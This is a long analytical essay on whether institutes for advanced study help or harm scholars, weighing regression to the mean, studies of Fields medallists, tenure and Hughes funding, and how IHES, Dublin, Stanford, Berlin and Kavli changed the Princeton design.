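If the scores follow a bell curve, about one scientist in 740 scores 3 or more, and about one in 28 scores 1.8 or more. A move from the first group to the second looks a lot like a decline from superb to only good. About 7% of the people hired would do at least as well as before, and a critic could describe them as the few who escaped.

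Hamming's comparison can't show whether an institute harms or helps its scientists. If the institute in this example improved everybody's work by half a standard deviation, its scientists would average 2.3 in the second decade. That is a decline from 3, so Hamming would still have thought that the institute had ruined them.

Hamming gave a partial answer while discussing luck in general. He argued that great science can't be mostly luck, because people like Einstein and Shannon did several great things. If he was right, the correlation is higher than 0.6. At 0.9, the expected fall would be only from 3 to 2.7, and a large drop would need another explanation. Professors the Institute appointed for twenty years of good work should also fall back less than those it chose for one brilliant theorem, because luck partly evens out over a long record. But Hamming gave no measurements, so we can't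 tell whether the decline he noticed was larger than the expected fall.

Age could produce the same pattern. In the talk, Hamming said that mathematicians and theoretical physicists mostly did their most valued work when young, and in the book he wrote that there were very few exceptions. If so, any employer that hired them in middle age would seem to have ruined them. Hamming thought the decline happened partly because successful scientists end up on committees. The Institute spares its professors most committee work, so by this argument it should slow their decline.

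When somebody asked Hamming how much luck had shaped his career, he replied, "I don't know the alternate branches." He meant that he couldn't compare his life with the lives he might have led. We can't make that comparison for the Institute's professors either.

As with the Institute's successes, the fairest comparison would be with people who turned it down, since they too would grow older and regress to the mean. Those who refused professorships include Birkhoff, Feynman, Bellah and, according to the encyclopedia article *Einstein–Oppenheimer relationship*, Wolfgang Pauli. Feynman did his Nobel-winning work after turning the Institute down, which is consistent with his theory. But four people from several subjects can't settle much, so researchers have had to study the effects of teaching, tenure and prizes in larger groups elsewhere.

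Counting papers doesn't do much to test the charge either. Pais reported that about 300 mathematicians worked at the Institute between 1948 and 1953, and that their work there led to more than 500 papers. At least some of them were therefore productive, but most were visitors, and Hamming's charge concerned established scientists who came and stayed.

### Separate tables

Some critics blamed the professors' isolation from one another. In January 1935 Oppenheimer, then a 30-year-old physicist in California, visited Princeton and wrote to his brother Frank that it was a madhouse, with "solipsistic luminaries shining in separate & helpless desolation" (*Letters and Recollections*, Oppenheimer, 1980). He added that Einstein was "completely cuckoo".

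This was a private joke after a very short visit, though people often quote it as a verdict on the Institute. Oppenheimer was also explaining why he had turned down an approach from Hermann Weyl, and said that he would be of no use at such a place. At Berkeley he had a busy group of students and a weekly seminar shared with Stanford, so Princeton probably did seem lonely to him. Frank later attributed the remark to "youthful cockiness".

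Other evidence from the 1930s suggests that people at the Institute weren't isolated. Its mathematicians still shared a building, Fine Hall, with the university's, and both groups met for tea every afternoon. One former student recalled in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Adventures in Fine Hall* that the place frightened him at first but became friendly because of the tea. Einstein was collaborating too, and submitted his famous paper with Podolsky and Rosen that March. Still, the Institute had few physicists then, and Paul Dirac, a leading quantum theorist visiting that year, was away in Georgia. A physicist could reasonably have felt that there weren't enough people to talk to.

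Oppenheimer later became much more sympathetic to scientists who wanted to be left alone. In 1945, according to Time's *The Eternal Apprentice*, he asked a Senate committee to protect small institutions that gave scientists "leisure and privacy". He took over the Institute two years later, though he still joked that people could sit and think there, but that one could only be sure of the sitting. In a speech published as *On Albert Einstein* (Oppenheimer, 1966), he said that Einstein's approach had failed him in his Princeton years, but that "he had a right to that failure". He thought a solitary researcher could still make a startling discovery but would need more strength of character than before. This is a good defence of letting a few exceptional people take the risk, but a poor reason to isolate a nervous 26-year-old.

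George Kennan, an American diplomat and historian, came to the Institute in 1950 and became a professor there a few years later. *The life of the mind* (2013), a blog post, reproduces his complaint about relations between subjects there, from a book by the historian Sam Schweber. Kennan wrote that Oppenheimer had dreamed of a "rich and harmonious fellowship of the mind", which developed to some extent within each subject but hardly at all between them. Mathematicians and historians kept sitting at separate tables in the cafeteria, which bewildered and disappointed Oppenheimer.

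Oppenheimer's secretary, Verna Hobson, told a similar story in a 1979 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Oppenheimer tried mixing up the offices so that people from different subjects would run into each other, but it didn't achieve much. She could remember only one real collaboration between subjects, when a physicist and an archaeologist used radioactive carbon to date some finds. She also thought that removing the ordinary frictions of academic life had led to crueller ones. The worst fights were over appointments in other people's subjects. Once Veblen, who had by then retired from the faculty, walked into a meeting and refused to leave, so Oppenheimer adjourned it and took everyone else to another room.

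The mathematicians had fought Kennan's appointment as a professor because they didn't think his writings were scholarship. In 1955 five of them voted against him, while 13 other professors voted in favour. Pais, who tried to calm the mathematicians down, thought Kennan's later books fully justified the appointment. Hobson was loyal to Oppenheimer and blamed mathematicians for most of the trouble, so her account gives only one side.

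Kennan and Hobson described a failure to bring different subjects together, which made governing the Institute unpleasant. This doesn't show that the professors' research suffered, since a number theorist can do excellent work without ever having lunch with a historian. It is also much weaker evidence that the Institute's researchers lacked people to talk to about their own work. Hobson remarked that most of the physicists sat around talking physics, and that Einstein was unusual in not doing so.

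### What evidence would support each explanation

Most of these explanations are plausible for some people, and one could test them separately.

| Possible cause | Who is most at risk | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt with no duty to fall back on | Young researchers in their first months | New members get stuck more often than similar researchers with light teaching duties, and giving some of them a small duty helps |
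| No questions from students or experimenters | People with permanent posts in fields that depend on new facts | Professors who keep students or a second post start more new lines of work than equally able colleagues who don't |
| Fame | Prizewinners anywhere | Winners drop small problems more than near-winners of the same age do, with a larger gap at the Institute than at universities |
| Staying with old problems | Established researchers in fast-changing fields | Institute professors change topics less often than their university peers, and other people increasingly ignore the old topics |
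| Too much comfort | Researchers who could redesign the problem when resources run short | Moderate shortages lead to more useful new methods than abandoned projects |

The best direct evidence is for the guilt, which Pais saw year after year, but he was describing newcomers, many of whom got over it. A lack of outside questions is probably the bigger danger for someone with a permanent post in a field like physics, where a theorist can spend years on an idea that experimenters could have ruled out. Pure mathematicians are at less risk because they can check each other's proofs, and so are visitors, because most of them soon return to a university.

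The case against comfort is the weakest. Hamming had good stories about shortages, but a funder who deliberately made researchers uncomfortable would be relying on the few cases where discomfort helped. The Institute's offer to Feynman was more sensible, because it would have left his time largely free while giving him students who would ask him questions and a duty to fall back on in bad months.

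## What studies of teaching, tenure, prizes and funding show

Nobody has assigned scholars to the Institute at random, so researchers can only estimate its effect from the careers of people it chose. They have also studied parts of the Institute's arrangement elsewhere, among mathematicians who win a major prize, professors who get tenure, and biologists whose funder stops asking for deliverables. None of these people worked in quite the same conditions as an Institute professor, but the studies have comparison groups, unlike the Institute's prize counts or Hamming's claim that it ruined good scientists.

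### Mathematicians who move

*Productivity and mobility in academic research* (Dubois, Rochet and Schlenker, 2013) followed 32,574 mathematicians around the world from 1984 to 2006. It measured their output by their articles in 98 leading journals. Each article's score is its length in pages multiplied by the square of its journal's citation rate, and co-authors share the score equally. A 30-page article by one author in the *Annals of Mathematics*, where articles averaged 1.98 citations within five years, scores about 118. The same article in a journal averaging 0.5 citations scores 7.5.

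By this measure, the Institute's mathematicians were among the most productive in the world. They averaged 33.2 weighted pages a year, compared with 25.7 at Princeton University and 25.0 at Harvard. Excluding very small departments, only IHES in France had a higher average.

To find out how much of this came from the place, Dubois and his colleagues looked at people who moved. Suppose a mathematician produces 40 weighted pages a year both at the Institute and later at the University of Wisconsin, where her new colleagues average 10. The Institute's high average then reflects its choice of her, since she does just as well without it. With enough moves, one can split each person's yearly output into parts:

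output = person + university + field + year + chance

Before this adjustment, the Institute's mathematicians produced about 23 more weighted pages a year than Wisconsin's, which had the lowest average of the 20 departments compared. After the adjustment, the Institute's effect was about 1 weighted page below Wisconsin's. The standard error was almost 5, so the true difference probably lies between 11 pages below and 8 above.

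That range is too wide to tell whether the Institute helps or harms the people who work there. But even +8 would be only a little over a third of the original gap, so most of the gap seems to be a selection effect. The same was true of other famous departments. Harvard's advantage over Wisconsin disappeared, and New York University's apparent benefit of about 13 weighted pages a year became a loss of about 3 when Dubois and colleagues left out a journal that the university publishes.

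Some weaknesses in the estimate make the Institute look worse than it is. The Institute tends to appoint people after a great success, so regression to the mean lowers its estimate. A mathematician who visits for a year may also publish the work after going home, and the home university then gets the credit. The result also depends on how journals' influence is measured. With a more common measure, the Institute was below the average department before the adjustment and slightly above it afterwards, though the adjusted estimate was even more uncertain.

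The data record where people work only when they publish, so they would miss a professor who stopped publishing altogether. This is their biggest gap as a test of the critics' charge, because Beard and Toynbee were worried about such professors. The estimate is also of little use for judging posts for life, since most of the Institute's researchers are temporary members.

Two other results bear on how such a place should work. Mathematicians published about 1.2 more weighted pages a year for each previous move between departments, even after allowing for differences between individuals and universities. This fits the Institute's practice of bringing in visitors, though mathematicians whose work is starting to go well probably also get more invitations to move. Among mathematicians who kept publishing, output typically rose for about ten years and then stayed almost level until the end of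 their careers, though Hamming may still be right that mathematicians do their very best work young.

### What the Fields Medal does to its winners

In *Prizes and Productivity* (2013), Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 contenders, mathematicians who could plausibly have won but didn't. The contenders had each won at least one of six other major prizes and had produced heavily cited early work. Such people are easy to find because the committee awards few medals and has a strict age limit. One contender, Oded Schramm, missed the cut-off for the 2002 medal by about three weeks.

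The medallists and the contenders both published three to four papers a year until the medallists won and the contenders had their last chance to win. After that, the medallists published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the contenders' record, a fall of about 24%, allowing for age, calendar year and each person's usual rate. They were also more likely to go a whole year without publishing, and their papers attracted fewer citations. Their chance of an outstanding year, with citations per paper in the top 0.5% of all mathematicians, fell by 7.5 percentage points according to the table of results, or 15.6 according to the text.

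Regression to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because Borjas and Doran also chose the contenders for outstanding early work, so their output should have fallen back just as much. The choice of contenders is a more serious problem. Two of the six prizes used to choose them, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to older mathematicians, so some contenders were included partly because they did well later in life. This makes the medallists' later years look worse by comparison. When Borjas and Doran left out the eight contenders with those prizes, the difference shrank from 1.4 papers a year to 0.9, which is barely statistically significant. The medal probably reduces its winners' output, but perhaps by a third less than the main result suggests.

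Borjas and Doran also found that the medallists worked in unfamiliar fields more often after winning. Using the American Mathematical Society's classification of papers into 73 fields, they defined each mathematician's familiar fields as the two in which that person had published most before the medal, plus the fields most closely linked to those by citations. Before the medal, about 5% of both groups' papers fell outside these fields. Afterwards the share rose to about 10% for the contenders and 25% for the medallists.

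Moving into an unfamiliar field takes time. A paper in a new field took about 0.2 years longer to appear than one in a familiar field. The medal raised the chance that a paper was in a new field by about 15 percentage points, and both groups were publishing about four papers a year when it was awarded. So the medallists' extra exploration cost them roughly

0.15 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.12

of a year in every year, or 12% of their time. That is half of the 24% fall. This is a rough calculation, since a paper in a new field could also be late for other reasons, such as a busy year of travel.

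This half of the fall reflects moves into new subjects rather than stagnation. Stephen Smale won the medal in 1966 after solving a famous problem about high-dimensional shapes. He told a young physicist that he was working on oscillators, such as pendulums and springs, which physicists learn about early in their training. That work helped lay the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. David Mumford moved from pure mathematics to the study of vision. Voevodsky turned to computer-checked proofs, and counting his papers would have captured little of the value of that change. The citation counts also came from a limited set of mainly mathematical journals, so they probably missed some of the medallists' influence on biology or economics.

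But three successful explorers don't show that the exploration was worth it on average. The other half of the fall has no clear explanation. Borjas and Doran suggested that medallists might take more leisure, or might feel that small results were no longer good enough for them, which is close to what Hamming said about fame. The medallist Cédric Villani blamed invitations to sit on juries, give speeches and appear on television. If he was right, an institute that protected its professors from such demands could help.

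### Before and after tenure

Tenure gives a university professor a permanent job after a trial period of several years. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, tracked the papers of 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after.

In every discipline, publication rates rose steeply before tenure and peaked around the time professors received it. Rates then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science, where most professors published less than before. Almost no one in any field stopped publishing.

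The break came at tenure whether people got it six or fourteen years after their doctorate, so age alone doesn't explain it. Tripodi and colleagues found that output changed smoothly among graduates of similar doctoral programmes who had gone to Europe or to government laboratories, and among university researchers who weren't eligible for tenure.

In an interview for Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggested that teams and steady funding may keep laboratory scientists productive, while mathematicians and sociologists work more on their own. This loosely fits Feynman's view that researchers need contact with students and experiments. But the head of a laboratory shares authorship with students and junior researchers who have their own reasons to publish, so the laboratory's output can stay steady even if its head has run out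 of ideas. The pattern was the same for papers on which the professor was the lead author, but in many laboratories the head gets that position even when somebody else did most of the work.

The mathematicians' decline also seems to contradict the finding by Dubois and his colleagues that output stays level over a career, but the two studies measured different things. Tripodi's team counted papers by Americans in the years around a single promotion. Dubois's team counted pages, weighted by journal, and averaged over people who got permanent jobs at different ages and in different countries, which would blur a peak just before tenure.

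Tenure is supposed to let people take risks, and there is some evidence that they do. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure. Their papers also became more novel, meaning that they more often cited combinations of journals that rarely appear together. But in all 15 disciplines, a smaller share of their papers became hits, which Tripodi's team defined as the 5% most cited in the same subfield and year.

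Taking more risks and producing fewer hits could be worthwhile if the rare successes were large enough, but five years is too short to tell. Part of the fall in hits may also be regression to the mean, because universities give tenure to people who have recently done well, and the study left out everyone who was turned down. Comparing them with researchers in Europe and in government laboratories doesn't solve this problem, because those researchers weren't selected for doing well in the same years.

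One result fits Hamming's advice to change fields. Among the roughly 5,000 professors who took up a new topic, papers on the new topic were more likely to become hits than papers that continued the old topics behind the professors' best work before tenure. The comparison leaves out those who tried to change topics but never published on a new one. Nearly all the professors in the comparison also kept working on at least one old topic, which is safer than dropping everything.

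In 2022, Florida made tenure less secure by introducing regular reviews of tenured professors at its public universities. Simon Quach and Zhengyi Yu of the University of Southern California compared these universities with public universities in nearby states. According to TaxProf Blog's *The Impact Of Post-Tenure Review On Faculty Productivity And Retention* (2025), the share of tenure-track professors leaving each year rose from about 4% to about 5%, and many of those who left were young and productive. The professors who stayed published no more than before, even those most at risk of failing a review. New recruits had weaker records than earlier ones.

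Jason Jewell, the chief academic officer of Florida's state university system, replied in *No Brain Drain from the SUS's Post-Tenure Review* (2025) that the study had severe limitations and too little evidence for its conclusions. He was defending his employer's policy, but some caution is reasonable. The departures began before the first round of reviews, so the study mostly measured how professors reacted to the prospect of being reviewed. Papers in mathematics or economics can take years to appear, so any extra effort might not have shown up yet. Still, if secure jobs were making many professors lazy, one would expect the threat of losing them to have some effect on those most at risk.

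### Long funding with reviews

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH funded him, but the reviewers advised him to drop the third project. He spent most of his effort on it anyway, had good evidence by 1984 that the method worked, and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

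Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied a different funder to test whether scientists would take such gambles more often if they didn't have to defy their reviewers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private charity, pays chosen biologists for about five years at a time and lets them change projects as they like. A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project with clear deliverables.

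They compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who relied on NIH grants. Because Hughes picks very strong candidates, they gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the Hughes scientists in career age, NIH funding, earlier highly cited papers and other respects. They then compared how much each group's output changed.

| Effect of a Hughes appointment | Change |
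|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | +55% |
| Papers in the top 1% by citations | +97% |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own previous worst | +35% |

The Hughes scientists had more failures as well as more successes. If Hughes had merely picked people who were about to do well, one would expect fewer bad papers. The Hughes scientists also changed topics more than the others and worked on newer ones. Their output started to pull ahead only four or five years after the appointment, by which time many ordinary grants would have ended.

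Freedom alone may not have had such a large effect. The selection committee may have recognised adventurous scientists before their papers showed it. Hughes also paid generously, and its scientists didn't publish more papers per dollar than those who relied on the NIH. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a critical review of the evidence, called the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true, and questioned whether the model would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay and colleagues were themselves unsure how easily the programme could expand.

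People often cite this study in favour of funding people instead of projects, but Hughes also reviews the scientists it funds. At the end of each term they submit their five best papers and a short plan, and defend their work before a panel of eminent outsiders. About 15.5% of the scientists lost their appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the rest at the second, or about four in ten overall. How much they had achieved made little difference at the first review but mattered at the second. Those who failed got two more years of money to wind down or find another funder.

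Hughes scientists also kept their university posts and ran laboratories with 10 to 25 students and other researchers. They met every year to discuss and criticise their work. An Institute professor has similar freedom but no laboratory and no such reviews. The study is therefore good evidence for giving researchers several years before judging them, but it doesn't show whether they would do as well if nobody ever judged them.

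### Whether teaching helps research

Veblen thought teaching wore young mathematicians out, while Feynman thought it gave physicists questions to work on. Both could be right, since a class can take up a morning and also suggest a good problem.

De Philippis (2021), in *Multi-Task Agents and Incentives*, used a natural experiment to study how professors responded to stronger incentives to do research. They shifted effort from teaching to research. Tighter research requirements also led weaker researchers, who tended to be weaker teachers as well, to leave.

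This supports Veblen's complaint that teaching and research compete for time. It doesn't contradict Feynman, who argued that teaching helps during the months when a researcher has no ideas. A test of his claim would check whether researchers without classes stay stuck for longer. The link between teaching ability and research ability doesn't show that either activity helps the other, since good researchers may tend to be good teachers anyway.

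The study of mathematicians by Dubois and colleagues offers some indirect evidence about teaching. Rich American universities can afford to ask for less teaching, and their mathematicians produced more. But after the researchers controlled for differences between the mathematicians themselves, a larger endowment per student brought no gain, and possibly a small loss. They suggested that professors who have reached a rich university may feel less need to publish first-rate papers. However, mathematicians did slightly better at private universities than at public ones, which the researchers thought might be due to lighter teaching. They had no data on teaching hours, so these results can't settle whether a small amount of teaching would help.

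### How the critics' explanations fare

The studies give Hamming some support on fame and on old problems, but they complicate his claim that the Institute's professors stayed with the problems that had got them hired. Fields medallists, newly tenured professors and Hughes scientists all tended to try new topics when they had more freedom. Those who continued with old topics after tenure did have fewer hits with them, so he may have been right that staying with old topics is a bad idea but wrong that freedom encourages it. However, he was talking about people who had been at the Institute for decades, which is much longer than the five years after tenure that the research covers.

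| Study | Explanations it supports | Explanations it weakens | Explanations it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues on mathematicians who move | None clearly | Rapid decline with age | Guilt, fame, lack of outside questions |
| Borjas and Doran on Fields medallists | Fame | Freedom keeps people on old problems | Guilt, lack of outside questions |
| Tripodi and colleagues on tenure | Old problems yield less; weakly, lack of outside questions | Age as the whole cause | Guilt, fame |
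| Quach and Yu on Florida, as reported in TaxProf Blog | None | Too much comfort | Guilt, fame, lack of outside questions |
| Azoulay and colleagues on Hughes scientists | None | Too much comfort; freedom keeps people on old problems | Guilt, lack of outside questions |
| De Philippis on research incentives | None | None | Guilt, fame, lack of outside questions |

The evidence on fame is the most direct, but it applies to prizewinners anywhere, not just at the Institute. The evidence against the idea that comfort harms research is also fairly good, because generous funding was associated with more important work at Hughes and insecurity did not raise output in Florida.

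Feynman's explanation is still largely untested. The Hughes scientists all had students and experiments, and the mathematicians' slowdown after tenure could have other causes, including the committee work that often comes with promotion. None of these studies followed young researchers through their first months without duties, so Pais's memories remain the best evidence of the guilt they can feel.

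## How other institutes changed the design

Many founders have copied the Institute for Advanced Study, but most changed the design by shortening the appointments, asking for some teaching, choosing a common theme, joining a university or bringing in experimenters. Each change was meant to solve a problem with the Princeton arrangement, and each had a drawback.

The closest copy is the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES) near Paris, which the businessman Léon Motchane founded in 1958 for mathematicians and theoretical physicists. The Irish government set up the Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies in 1940. The Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, founded in 1954, and the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin, founded in 1981, mainly invite scholars for about a year. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, California, gathers physicists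 around a topic for weeks or months.

| Institute | Length of appointment | Teaching | Common theme | Tie to a university | Contact with experimenters or users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Professors until retirement; members for a term to a few years | None | Only in special years | Separate, but near one | Little, mostly through visitors |
| IHES | A few professors for life; visitors for about two months | None required | None | Separate, but near one | Little; some biologists |
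| Dublin | Permanent professors | Research students and six public lectures a year in the original plan | None within each school | Separate, but in a university city | Public audiences; an observatory from 1947 |
| Stanford centre | A year at first; later from two weeks to nine months | None | None at first; working groups from 2014 | Part of Stanford since 2008 | Some working groups include non-academics |
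| Berlin | One academic year | None, but a weekly colloquium | None | Separate | Mostly fellows from other subjects |
| Kavli | Weeks or months for visitors | None for visitors | Yes | Part of a university | Depends on the programme |

### A handful of professors near Paris

IHES kept lifetime posts but gave them to very few people. In 2010 it had five permanent professors, all hired before they were 40, according to the *Rapport d'évaluation de l'Institut des hautes études scientifiques* (2010) by AERES, the French agency that then evaluated research institutions. The professors had no teaching or administrative duties. About 250 visitors came every year, and IHES had room for only one in four or five of those who asked to come.

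AERES counted seven Fields medallists among the ten mathematics professors IHES had hired since 1958. The count seems to include Alain Connes, who holds an honorary chair there and was a professor at the Collège de France. Hugo Duminil-Copin and Hong Wang have won the medal since the count.

The dates in IHES's *History* are better evidence for permanent posts than Princeton's. Of the nine Fields medalists at IHES, only René Thom had already won when he arrived. Alexander Grothendieck, Pierre Deligne, Jean Bourgain and Duminil-Copin won six to nine years after arriving, so IHES had time to help them. The other four won within three years and had probably done much of the work elsewhere. But selection could also explain these dates, since IHES hires brilliant mathematicians while they are still young enough to win. Some medals are also counted for both institutes, such as that of Bourgain,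 who moved to Princeton in the year he won.

AERES thought the institute's recent prizewinners probably wouldn't have settled in France without these conditions. That is plausible, and a good reason for France to pay for IHES, but it doesn't show that the conditions improved their work.

With so few professors, IHES covered only a small part of mathematics. AERES found almost no analysis, combinatorics or statistics there, and many French mathematicians never had any contact with the institute. Later appointments helped, and in its *Résumé final de l'évaluation de l'unité* (2019), Hcéres, the agency that replaced AERES, welcomed a wider range of subjects that now included probability. IHES has also created junior professor positions, which are featured in its newsletter, *Bois-Marie* (2025).

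### Grothendieck at IHES

Grothendieck was one of the first two professors at IHES. He was stateless, which made it hard for French public institutions to employ him, but IHES was private and could hire whom it liked. He took up his post in March 1959 and started a seminar that May.

One of his main goals was to prove some conjectures by André Weil. Like the Langlands programme, they concern how many solutions an equation has among the remainders after division by a prime number p. For a well-behaved equation in two unknowns, Weil had already proved that the number of solutions N, including any "at infinity", satisfies

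|N − (p + 1)| ≤ 2g√p

where g is the number of holes in the surface that the same equation describes when its unknowns are complex numbers. If p is 101 and the surface has one hole, like a doughnut, N must lie between 82 and 122. So the shape of a smooth surface limits a count of separate solutions. Weil conjectured similar rules for equations with more unknowns, but mathematicians had no good way to talk about holes in a finite set of points.

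Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry to make this possible. He replaced curves and surfaces with more general objects called schemes, which let mathematicians study an equation for every prime at once. With Michael Artin and others, he then developed étale cohomology, a way to detect the equivalent of holes in schemes. Deligne used it to prove the last of Weil's conjectures in 1973, while he was a professor at IHES. Grothendieck and his collaborators wrote about 7,500 pages.

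Nobody required Grothendieck to teach, but he taught a great deal. IHES gives no degrees, so his students enrolled at universities in and around Paris. He told Luc Illusie to write up notes for the seminar, even though Illusie protested that he knew nothing about algebraic geometry, and then spent hours going through the notes with him, comment by comment. He also gave visitors problems that suited them. Nicholas Katz came as a young researcher and had to lecture on a subject he had barely heard of. Grothendieck had the contact with students that Feynman thought scholars at Princeton lacked, because he wanted it and there were universities nearby.

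Grothendieck worked on the foundations of his subject "seven days a week, twelve hours a day, for ten years", according to his colleague David Ruelle, whom Jackson quotes in *Comme Appelé du Néant*.

Grothendieck left IHES over military funding. The institute was often short of money in the 1960s, and in some years it took up to about 5% of its budget from the French military. In late 1969 the professors insisted that Motchane stop taking this money. He agreed, but accepted a grant from the army minister a few months later. Grothendieck tried to persuade the other professors to resign with him, but he resigned alone in May 1970, aged 42. He gave up his leading role in mathematics and started a group called Survival, which campaigned against military and environmental dangers.

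Grothendieck later wrote that his 25 years of mathematics had led to "a long spiritual stagnation". He thought he had put too much of himself into mathematics, not that he had run out of ideas, so his case doesn't fit the warnings of Beard and Toynbee. It fits Flexner's view that the real danger of freedom was overwork, and is a much better example than the ones in Flexner's article.

A large endowment might have prevented the quarrel, because Motchane took the army's money when he was short of funds. But Grothendieck had also visited Vietnam during the war and lived through the French protests of 1968, so he might have left anyway. His resignation shows a risk of having so few professors, since one person was leading much of the institute's best-known work. IHES was lucky to have just hired Deligne, largely on Grothendieck's recommendation.

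IHES still depends on others for most of its income. In 2008 it got half from the French research ministry and only 9% from its investments, whereas the institute in Princeton gets more than half from its endowment. Ministry money is probably more reliable than Motchane's early gifts were, but it gives the government a reason to ask what French mathematicians get in return.

### Asking professors to teach or lecture

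AERES thought the professors at IHES should do more for their colleagues in France. It suggested that they teach doctoral courses or supervise students at the university in nearby Orsay, without taking on committee work. Every previous evaluation committee had made a similar recommendation, to little effect. Professors with posts for life and no duties can ignore such advice, so an institute that wants them to teach should say so before it hires them. IHES did have some students in June 2018, when seven of its 24 researchers were working on doctorates, according to Hcéres.

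The founders of the Dublin institute planned for some duties from the start. Éamon de Valera, the Irish prime minister and a former mathematics student, wanted a school of theoretical physics. The Dublin Institute for Advanced Studies' *Constitution of the Institute* describes a 1939 plan for the institute to have research students and for each professor to give six public lectures a year, each at least an hour long. Arthur Conway, whom de Valera wanted as director, objected that perhaps two people in Dublin would understand a lecture on a research subject.

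Conway turned out to be too pessimistic. The school's first director was Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who had left Austria after the Nazis took over. In 1943, as part of his duties, he gave public lectures on how physics might explain living cells, and several hundred people came. He published them as *What Is Life?*, and James Watson and Francis Crick both said the book had influenced them before they worked out the structure of DNA.

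Still, the public couldn't correct Schrödinger's physics. In 1947 he announced a unified field theory like the one Einstein was looking for, and it came to nothing. Public lectures could also cause trouble. A satirical columnist wrote that the institute's first achievement had been trying to show that there were "two St Patricks and no God". The institute's council was outraged, and the newspaper gave £50 to the Red Cross to settle the matter, according to The Irish Times' *Erwin Schrödinger in Dublin*.

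Some institutes have gone further and added a graduate school. The Max-Weber-Kolleg in Erfurt, Germany, has both a graduate school and fellowships. In the Kolleg's *Wissenschaftsrat presents new recommendation on Institutes for Advanced Study* (2021), its directors said that new recommendations from the Wissenschaftsrat, Germany's science council, confirmed that they were on the right path. The directors were not neutral, but combining the two is sensible. Doctoral students know enough to ask useful questions about research, and supervising a few of them takes less time than teaching large classes of beginners, which Veblen complained about.

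### Limiting everyone to a year

The Stanford centre has no permanent professors, which avoids the risk of their stagnating there for decades. The Ford Foundation paid for it, and The Harvard Crimson's *Buck and Sears Directing Behavioral Study* reported a plan for a six-year programme, mainly for promising young postdoctoral researchers. In practice, scholars came to the centre for a year away from their universities. They chose their own research, and the centre organised seminars and shared meals.

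The Wissenschaftskolleg offers a similar year to scholars from any subject. Its fellows have to live there, eat together once a day and attend a colloquium every Tuesday, where one of them presents their work and the others discuss it for an hour. These duties are light, but they guarantee that each fellow will hear questions from people outside their field. The two governments that fund the institute also commissioned an outside evaluation, the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin* (2016), which asked them to report back after three years. An institute can accept this kind of review without asking its fellows for deliverables.

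Short stays do not guarantee contact between scholars. Margaret Levi, who became the Stanford centre's director in 2014, had been a fellow there and admired it. But in Social Science Space's *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014), she said it had become a "monastic, or hermetic, kind of place" as soon as it started. It protected individual scholars so carefully that protecting them became its main operating principle. Scholars who have nine months to finish a book have good reason to stay in their offices.

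A year-long stay was also becoming harder to arrange. Fewer scholars could easily take their families to California, and the centre lost people because housing near Stanford had become so expensive. Levi planned stays of two weeks to nine months, with collaborations that would continue afterwards. Shorter stays make it easier to accept an invitation, but they leave less time for starting something new.

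The centre's former fellows include 22 Nobel laureates, though this count has the same weaknesses as Princeton's. As fellows, John Rawls wrote *A Theory of Justice* and Albert Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Levi admitted it is very hard to prove that these books wouldn't have been written without the centre. She was more confident about a book she had written there with several other people, because the stay had brought the group together. Her distinction is reasonable, though she was also arguing for a move towards group work.

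Other centres have had the same trouble measuring their effect. In 2009 and 2010, the School for Advanced Research, an anthropology centre in Santa Fe, brought several of them together to discuss it. According to the School's *Building Program Assessment and Institutional Accountability in Not-for-Profit Centers for Advanced Research* (2011), the centres struggled to tell whether their fellows did well because they had chosen good people or because they had helped them. Participants suggested comparing fellows with strong applicants who had narrowly missed out, a test that would also suit Princeton. A few centres agreed to try a joint evaluation, but changes of leadership had delayed it by the time of the report. Many participants were nervous about evaluation.

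The School did compare its long-term researchers with those in American anthropology departments, and they scored about as well as researchers in the top departments. But awards made up about half of the School's score, and the report attributed this largely to senior scholars with long careers. The score therefore reflects whom the School attracted more than its effect on them.

### Gathering people around a theme

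The Kavli Institute gives its visitors a common subject. AERES, comparing institutes of this kind with IHES, explained that a scientific committee typically chooses themes several years ahead and invites specialists to spend a semester on each. The Simons Institute in Berkeley does something similar for theoretical computer science. Because the organisers invite people who work on the same subject, visitors don't have to rely on chance to find someone who understands their problem.

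Data on the Kavli Institute's results look impressive. Kinney (2007), in *National scientific facilities and their science impact on nonbiomedical research*, compared American research centres and universities by how often other researchers cited their papers. A group has an h index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each. Large groups have an advantage, so Kinney divided the index by N^0.4, where N is the number of papers. The Kavli Institute had 972 papers from the 1990s and an h index of 103, which gives

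103 / 972^0.4 ≈ 6.6

This was the highest score in the study. Harvard scored about 6.2, and American physics departments as a whole scored 4.0.

However, many of the authors were visitors with jobs elsewhere, so the score partly measures whom the institute invited. The choice of themes probably raises the score too, because organisers pick active subjects, where papers attract more citations. Kinney also warned against comparing institutes that cover a single field with universities that cover many.

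Themes have their own drawbacks. A committee can't schedule a programme on an idea that nobody has had yet, and a subject that looked exciting when the committee chose it may look less exciting by the time the visitors arrive. Organisers may also invite their friends. A consortium of ten institutes modelled on the Princeton institute tries to prevent this by requiring its members to assess each candidate individually, so that nobody gets in merely as part of a group.

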